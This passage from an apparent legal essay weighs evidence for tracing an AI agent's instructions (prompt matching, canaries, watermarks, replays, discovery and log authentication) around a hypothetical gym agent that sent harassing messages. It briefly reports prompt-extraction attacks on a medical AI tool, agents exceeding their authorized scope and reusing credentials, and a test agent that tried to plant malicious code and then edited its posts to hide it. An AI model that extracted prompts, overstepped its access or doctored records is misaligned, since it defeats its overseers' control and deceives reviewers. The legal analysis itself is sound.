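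PCAST's critics included forensic statisticians who preferred likelihood ratios. They objected that an error rate for "match" and "no match" treats a borderline match and an overwhelming one alike. A likelihood ratio can reflect the difference, but only if data support it. In the 2010 English case *R v T*, a shoe-print expert had calculated a ratio from rough figures on how common the shoe's pattern and size were, then reported only a verbal conclusion. The Court of Appeal held that experts shouldn't use such formulas for footwear without reliable statistics. Many statisticians criticized the ruling, because an expert who avoids the formula still has to assume something about how common the shoe is.

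Authorship evidence has the same problem. No one could tell from the FBI's threat database how often ordinary writers mark footnotes with an asterisk, so any ratio based on that database would have been precise but unjustified.

### AI-text detectors as proof

Universities and schools have begun to rely on programs that estimate whether AI wrote a text, and some students they punished have sued. These cases don't decide whether such a program would satisfy Rule 702, because a court reviewing school discipline usually asks only whether the school followed fair procedures and had a rational basis for its decision.

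Hingham High School in Massachusetts punished a student for using AI on a history project, and his parents asked a federal court to raise his grade and clear his record. In November 2024, the judge refused, finding that the school had good grounds for concluding that he had used AI. Turnitin, a program that checks student work, had flagged the text. The teacher had also checked the document's revision history, which showed that the student had spent about 52 minutes on it, compared with seven to nine hours for most classmates. Some of the books he cited didn't exist.

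In early 2026, a New York state judge reached the opposite result in a case against Adelphi University. The university had relied heavily on a Turnitin score in finding that a first-year student used AI to write an essay. The student denied it and produced results from other detectors that classified the essay as human-written. The judge found that the university's decision had no valid basis and ordered it to clear the student's record.

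Both outcomes are reasonable because the evidence differed. Anyone can check whether a book exists, and a student can explain a short revision history, perhaps with notes or an earlier draft. But an accused student has almost no way to answer a detector's score.

The meaning of a score also depends on how many students cheat. Suppose a detector catches 90 percent of AI-written essays and wrongly flags 1 percent of honest ones. If 100 of 1,000 essays are AI-written, it will flag 90 of them and 9 honest ones, so about one accusation in eleven is false. If only 10 are AI-written, the same detector will flag 9 of them and about 10 honest ones, so more than half of the accusations are false.

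Some accusers make their own comparison instead. The University of Minnesota expelled a doctoral student whose examiners believed he had used AI on a written exam in 2024, and he sued in January 2025. The examiners had given ChatGPT the exam questions and found that its answers resembled his in structure and wording. He denied using AI. People who have studied the same material may organize their answers similarly, so the resemblance is hard to interpret without knowing how closely ChatGPT's answers resembled those of students who hadn't used AI.

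## How instruction tracing measures up to the courts' requirements

Researchers who trace an agent's instructions can give a court a measured error rate, which Fitzgerald couldn't do in *Van Wyk*. They can write the prompts themselves, build as many agents as they need, and count a method's mistakes. But a judge will also ask whether that rate applies to the case, and whether the result bears on the disputed fact, a requirement courts call fit. The table compares the methods on these points.

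| Method | Tests on known cases | Error rate | What a positive result supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | One large study with five unseen prompts | 7.3% false positives with fifty conversations per agent | The agents may share a prompt and base model |
| Reconstruction | Several studies, many with synthetic prompts | None for a single disputed line | The prompt may have contained something similar |
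| Action watermark | Several schemes, in simulated tasks | Measurable with random keys | The agent used the builder's key, or someone copied marked steps |
| Exact canary | Conversations and practice websites | Coincidence is calculable and tiny | An account received the planted text |
| Canary made of patterns | Synthetic conversations, archived web pages, hacking exercises | 1.5 to 10.6% false positives | An account probably received the planted patterns |
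| Replay | Possible in the case itself | Sampling error is calculable; other errors are unknown | The line changed how often the agent acts that way |

Only a replay addresses whether the instruction caused the act. If the gym admits the agent was its own and denies only that the line about guilt caused the act, even a perfect match or canary wouldn't fit the dispute.

### Testing and error rates

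A defense expert will want to repeat the tests. Chocron and colleagues released their trained detectors and most of their data, and anyone with a laptop can regenerate their canary figures in minutes. White and colleagues share de-identified versions of their airline conversations on request. Ji and colleagues published the code for their action watermark but didn't keep the files from three of their checks, including a rebuild of the method from scratch. Most of these methods date from 2026, so other teams have had little time to look for problems.

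For watermarks and exact canaries, an expert can calculate the risk of coincidence for the disputed evidence itself. With an action watermark, the expert does this by comparing the owner's key with random keys. Ji and colleagues checked the calibration of this test with 200 keys. At a cutoff meant to pass 1 percent of records by chance, 0.70 percent passed with one model and 0.62 percent with another.

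Arithmetic is enough to estimate the chance that a canary matches another code by coincidence. A random code of eight letters and digits has 36⁸, or about 2.8 trillion, possible values. If the vendor's logs for the search window contained a billion other random codes of the same length, the chance that any of them matched the canary would be about 1 in 2,800. These calculations don't cover a stolen key, a copied record or a mistake in the search.

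The error rate of a canary made of patterns depends on how common the patterns are, so it has to be measured on similar data. It also depends heavily on the cutoff. On web pages, requiring all five planted patterns instead of four lowered the false positive rate from 10.6 to 2.0 percent and the detection rate from 96.9 to 86.3 percent, which raised the likelihood ratio from about 9 to 43. An expert who picks the cutoff after seeing the result could make the same evidence look weak or strong, so the court should ask for proof that the expert chose it beforehand.

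The sampling error of a replay depends on the number of runs, but nobody has measured how often replays fail because the engineers used the wrong model version or an incomplete history. Experts could measure this rate by staging incidents. One team would build some agents whose behavior depends on a particular line of the operator's instructions and others whose behavior doesn't. A second team, without being told which were which, would try to tell them apart from the surviving records.

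### What a match is worth

White and colleagues' matching test has a likelihood ratio of 10.4 with fifty conversations per agent (76.1 divided by 7.3) and 3.9 with a single pair of conversations. If the true source is one of a thousand equally likely agents, the odds that a particular agent is the source are 1 to 999 before a match. A match with the fifty-conversation test multiplies those odds by 10.4, raising them to about 1 to 96, or a probability of 1 percent. The table repeats the calculation for other numbers of equally likely suspects.

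| Equally likely suspects | Probability after a match from one pair | Probability after a match from fifty conversations per agent |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79% | 91% |
| 11 | 28% | 51% |
| 100 | 4% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 0.4% | 1% |

In a civil case, the claimant usually has to show that a fact is more likely than not. A match from fifty conversations meets this standard by itself only if there are at most 11 suspects, and a match from one pair only if there are at most four. The woman who canceled her gym membership has a single series of messages, so the limit of four is closer to her situation. Even the disputed cutoff in White and colleagues' appendix, with a ratio above 90, would raise the probability to only about 9 percent among 1,000 agents.

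A jury could easily misread the false positive rate. If an expert testifies that only 7.3 percent of unrelated agents would match, jurors may conclude that the gym's agent is 92.7 percent likely to be the source. This mistake, called the prosecutor's fallacy, treats the share of unrelated agents that match as the probability that a matching agent is unrelated.

The number of suspects has to come from other evidence. If the messages mentioned the woman's trainer by name, perhaps only the gym, its software supplier and a few former employees could have sent them. Investigators who started from that list and then found a match would have a fairly strong case. If they instead compared the messages with every agent they could reach and accused the gym because it scored highest, they would have to count all those agents as suspects.

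A failed match can also be evidence in a suspect's favor. The fifty-conversation test misses 23.9 percent of true matches and correctly rejects 92.7 percent of false ones, so a "no match" result is about 0.26 times as likely for a true match as for a false one. With two equally likely suspects, that result would lower the probability that the tested suspect is the source from 50 to about 20 percent. Courts have been more receptive to linguists who ruled a writer out than to those who identified one, and a defendant might similarly find it easier to introduce a failed match than an accuser would to introduce a successful one.

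### When the laboratory rate doesn't apply

The false positive rate depends on which agents the test has to tell apart. White and colleagues tested their method on five general personalities, such as playful and tactful. In the gym case, the alternative source is another company's customer-retention agent, whose instructions probably also mention friendliness, missed workouts and discounts. If the test wrongly matched such agents 30 percent of the time, the likelihood ratio would fall from 10.4 to 2.5, and the probability with 11 suspects would fall from 51 to 20 percent.

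The woman's evidence also differs from the experiment's conversations on assigned topics. She has messages that the agent wrote without being asked, possibly after weeks of accumulated history, and they may have passed through an email template or a program that shortens text.

A recording of the gym's agent made today might also not represent the agent that wrote to her in January. If the vendor has updated the model since then, the true match rate could be lower than 76.1 percent, which would make a non-match weak evidence of innocence.

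An expert could address much of this with a validation study for the case. They would collect prompts from comparable businesses, run them on the same model with the same kind of customer record, and give the matching program pairs of message series without revealing which pairs share a prompt. The court would then have an error rate for gym agents. As with human examiners, showing a false positive rate below 1 percent would take about 300 comparisons without a mistake, which is a lot of work for a dispute about harassing emails.

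### Copied, common or forged

Even if the method works perfectly and the gym's prompt did produce the messages, the gym could answer that somebody else was using its prompt. A match is just as likely under that explanation as it is if the gym sent the messages itself, so the likelihood ratio between the two explanations is 1, however accurate the test is.

A defendant could plausibly argue that someone else copied its prompt. OpenEvidence, which makes an AI tool for doctors, sued its competitor Pathway Medical in 2025 for allegedly extracting its system prompt. According to Bloomberg Government's *Trade Secrets Law Is Awkward Fit in AI Prompt-Hacking Lawsuit* (2025), the complaint accused Pathway of using stolen medical credentials to access the tool and then prompting it to reveal its instructions. Other operators might also use much the same prompt as the gym, because a consultant sold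 it to forty clients or because most of it is an agent program's default text.

The gym could also claim forgery. Imitating a chatty, guilt-inducing style takes little skill, and Ji and colleagues' experiments showed that records assembled from an owner's marked steps can pass as the owner's. Because forgery is possible, a guilty owner can also disown a genuine record by calling it forged.

Account evidence has a similar weakness. In August 2026, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler published an alert about agents that acted outside their authorized scope during security evaluations. The firm notes that several agents could reuse credentials left by earlier ones. A credential in a log therefore may not show which agent used it, or on whose behalf.

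Investigators can check most of these explanations against ordinary records. A claim that a rival copied the prompt is more believable if the gym's agent received a series of odd questions about its instructions before the harassment began. If the consultant sold the prompt, there will be invoices. Someone who forged the messages would also have needed the woman's address and the date she canceled.

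### Standards and acceptance

No agreed standard specifies how many conversations a matching test needs, who sets the cutoff, or whether the analyst may know which agent is under suspicion. White and colleagues propose rules for using their method, such as recording the reason for each investigation and stopping if a target reveals private information, but these rules protect privacy rather than accuracy. Chocron and colleagues want every canary request to leave an auditable record. They advise choosing cutoffs according to the consequences of a false match, but don't recommend a cutoff for use in court.

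Acceptance varies by method. Searching a log for an exact string is ordinary digital forensics, and a judge might not treat it as a novel technique. Replays use the principle of randomized experiments, which is accepted throughout science, although applying it to agents is new. Matching and reconstruction come from a small research community that still disagrees about what to call them. Under *Frye*, a party would have trouble showing that this community generally accepts either method.

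It is unclear whether any court has ruled on such evidence, because many rulings go unpublished. A judge might try the compromise from *Van Wyk* and let the expert describe similarities without naming a source. That would work for word counts and punctuation, but not for White and colleagues' best matching program, which returns a single score without listing similarities for jurors to assess.

### Obtaining the prompt itself

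A party to a US civil case can often avoid these problems by asking for the prompt. Discovery, the stage when the parties exchange evidence, covers anything that is relevant, not privileged and proportional to the needs of the case. The woman could request the gym's prompts under Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 34 and subpoena the model vendor under Rule 45. If she didn't know who ran the agent, she could sue an unnamed defendant and ask the court to let her subpoena the vendor or email provider for the name.

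The gym may object that its prompt is a trade secret. That objection doesn't automatically defeat the request, because a judge can restrict who sees the document, for example to the other side's lawyers and experts. But the requesting party has to show why it needs the material. In January 2026, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas refused to make OpenAI produce its source code in *X Corp. and X.AI LLC v. Apple Inc., et al*. The plaintiffs sought the code to show that Apple could have built their chatbot, Grok, into the iPhone. The magistrate judge found the code irrelevant to whether Apple had unlawfully excluded Grok. He added that he wouldn't order production of such sensitive material until the plaintiffs had tried to get the information elsewhere.

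The woman would have a better argument on relevance, because her claim is about what the gym told its agent to do. She might still have to show that she had first asked for less sensitive evidence, such as the manager's emails about the retention campaign.

There seems to be no published order requiring an operator to disclose a system prompt, but courts have ordered parties to produce related records. In copyright litigation in New York, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 20 million of the tens of billions of ChatGPT logs it keeps, with users' identities removed. A district judge upheld the order on 5 January 2026. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) explains that Wang treated users' privacy as one factor in deciding whether the request was proportional.

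That order would be of limited use for tracing accounts, because removing users' identities, which protects them in a dispute about copied newspaper articles, also removes the link between a conversation and an account. According to the National Law Review, Wang refused in the same litigation to make the New York Times produce material from its own internal AI tools, so a party can't assume that every AI record is open to discovery.

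The time available to produce records also matters. New Mexico's attorney general won a ruling in November 2025 that brought Meta's AI chatbot records into a lawsuit over harm to children. Meta had argued that this was infeasible with two months left to collect evidence, according to Axios' *AI chatbots loom over tech and social media lawsuits* (2025). When the article was published, it was still unclear which records Meta would have to produce.

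The clearest order about prompts concerns an expert witness. The Conservation Law Foundation sued Shell over a fuel terminal in Connecticut and called Naomi Oreskes, a historian of science. Her team had used GPT-4o to filter Shell's documents for relevance, and Shell asked for the prompts. In May 2026, a magistrate judge ordered the foundation to disclose them. He reasoned that selecting the documents was part of her method, and that an agreement protecting her notes and drafts didn't clearly cover prompts (Mayer Brown, 2026). According to the law firm Dechert, this appears to be the first federal decision requiring an expert to disclose AI prompts.

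A district judge affirmed the order in November and set a deadline of 18 December. According to Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026), he added that the prompts were part of the basis for Oreskes's opinions, and an expert's report has to disclose that basis anyway. But the foundation had told Shell that nobody stored the experimental prompts, so there was no complete record to hand over. After this ruling, an expert who traces instructions by reconstructing the gym's prompt, or by having a model score replayed messages, should expect to disclose every prompt used, including those from failed attempts.

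### Is a system prompt a trade secret?

The OpenEvidence case could have produced a ruling on this question. JD Supra's *Defending the Algorithm* sets out both positions. OpenEvidence described the system prompt as a proprietary asset that governs how its model answers. Pathway replied that querying a public interface is lawful reverse engineering, which is a recognized defense to a trade-secret claim.

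Both arguments have some merit. A company can keep a prompt confidential and gain an advantage from it, but it also puts the prompt in a product that may reveal it to strangers. The answer might depend on how the questioner gained access, since the reverse-engineering defense would be much harder to sustain if they used stolen credentials.

The case against Pathway ended after an acquisition without settling the question, according to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026). OpenEvidence's complaint in that case included claims of computer fraud and breach of contract as well as trade-secret theft. OpenEvidence also sued another competitor, Doximity, and the two companies settled in October 2026, according to Hughes's *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle* (2026). An investigator who questions an agent until it recites its instructions therefore takes a legal risk. A court order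 takes longer but avoids that risk and produces the actual text.

### Authenticating a log

Once the woman has a log, she must show that it is genuine. Federal Rule of Evidence 901 requires only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the log is what she claims. An engineer could explain how the vendor's system records each call and why the result is accurate. Distinctive contents, such as the names of the gym's trainers, also count as evidence that the log is genuine.

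Rule 902 lets a party use a written certificate in place of a live witness. Under Rule 902(13), a qualified person certifies that an electronic process produces accurate records. Rule 902(14) covers copies of electronic data, which the person certifying them normally checks by comparing the copy's hash with the original's. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and changing even one comma changes the code. The party must notify the other side, which can challenge the certificate.

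A matching hash shows that nobody altered the copy, but not whether someone edited the log before the copy was made or whether entries are missing.

A single log entry can prove that a line was in the prompt on a particular night, but it takes a complete record to prove that nothing else could have led the agent to act. If the vendor has only 29 of the 30 calls behind the woman's messages, the missing one might contain a branch employee's demand for results or an instruction that a stranger typed into the cancellation form. The operator's software may also have assembled the prompt from several files, and the vendor's log wouldn't show who wrote each part.

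Lowenstein Sandler points out that investigators normally test logs for completeness, continuity, origin and signs of alteration, and that agents make this harder because they can edit the records themselves. The firm cites a July 2026 incident in which a test agent from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. After a human reviewer challenged its contribution, the agent edited its earlier public posts to make them look harmless. Investigators needed independent records to establish what it had done.

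The firm suggests that companies pick one important agent and try to answer questions from records alone, such as which instructions and limits the agent had, which model and credentials it used, which records someone could edit, and which would still exist after 90 days. A company that can't answer these questions will also struggle to defend itself, since it may be unable to show that its instructions were harmless.

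Under Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 37(e), a judge can tell jurors to assume that lost electronic evidence was unfavorable to the party that lost it only if that party intended to keep the other side from using it. Routine deletion before anyone expected a lawsuit normally brings no penalty, so the woman should write to the gym and the vendor early, asking them to keep their logs.

### What signed prompts would add

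Operators and vendors could make logs harder to alter by linking the entries. For each call, the vendor would calculate a hash from the new record and the previous hash:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, recordₙ)

Changing or deleting an old record would then change every later hash. A vendor could still rewrite the whole chain, so it would have to give the latest hash to an independent party at regular intervals. Even then, the chain couldn't reveal a call that the vendor never recorded.

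A digital signature adds evidence of who approved a text. The gym would sign each version of its prompt with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key could confirm that the holder of the secret key had signed exactly those words. This would stop the gym from writing a polite prompt after the complaint and passing it off as January's. But the gym could sign a polite version and a cruel one in January, run the cruel one, and later show the court the polite one.

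To prevent this, the vendor would have to sign a receipt for every call, containing the time, the model version and hashes of the complete input and output. Adding random text before hashing would stop anyone from working out the prompt by trying likely wordings, so the gym could keep it secret until a judge ordered disclosure.

If the operator runs an open-weight model on its own machines, there is no vendor to sign anything. Some processors can instead sign a statement of which software they have loaded, which is called remote attestation. If that software also recorded the prompt and signed each output, an outsider could confirm which model and instructions had produced a message. This depends on the security of the chip and the recording software. It also requires the operator's cooperation, so it would mostly help honest companies prove what their agents were told. These measures would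 all give a replay a reliable starting point, but none would show whether the signed instruction caused the act.

### European rules on evidence and logs

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes it easier for injured people to get evidence from the company they sue. It treats software as a product and applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Once a claimant presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must protect trade secrets.

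If the defendant doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. It presumes that a defect caused the damage if the damage is of a kind typical of that defect. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant may need to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

Weak tracing evidence could be more useful under these rules than at a US trial. A match with a likelihood ratio of 10 won't prove who ran an agent, but together with the messages themselves it might make a claim plausible enough for a court to order disclosure of the prompt. The court then wouldn't need to rely on the match.

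The directive has limits that matter for the gym case. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, and some damage to property and data, so distress without a diagnosis isn't enough. The disclosure order applies only to the defendant, not to a vendor the woman hasn't sued. The gym might also argue that it only used the agent and didn't manufacture it. Under the directive, a business that develops a product for its own use is a manufacturer, but courts will have to decide whether writing a system prompt counts as developing a product. National law still governs claims based on the gym's negligence, because the European Commission withdrew a proposed directive on AI liability in 2025.

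The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness, to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The companies that provide and deploy these systems must keep any logs they control for at least six months. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery.

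Under the liability directive, a court also presumes a defect if a product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, and the directive's recitals mention products that lack legally required logging. Because of the postponement, the AI Act's logging duties can't support that presumption until December 2027 at the earliest. Even then, the Act requires a record of events relevant to risk and monitoring but doesn't expressly require companies to store the system prompt, the only record that could show what a company told its agent to do. A gym's retention agent probably wouldn't count as high-risk anyway, so the gym would have no duty under the Act to keep its system prompt.
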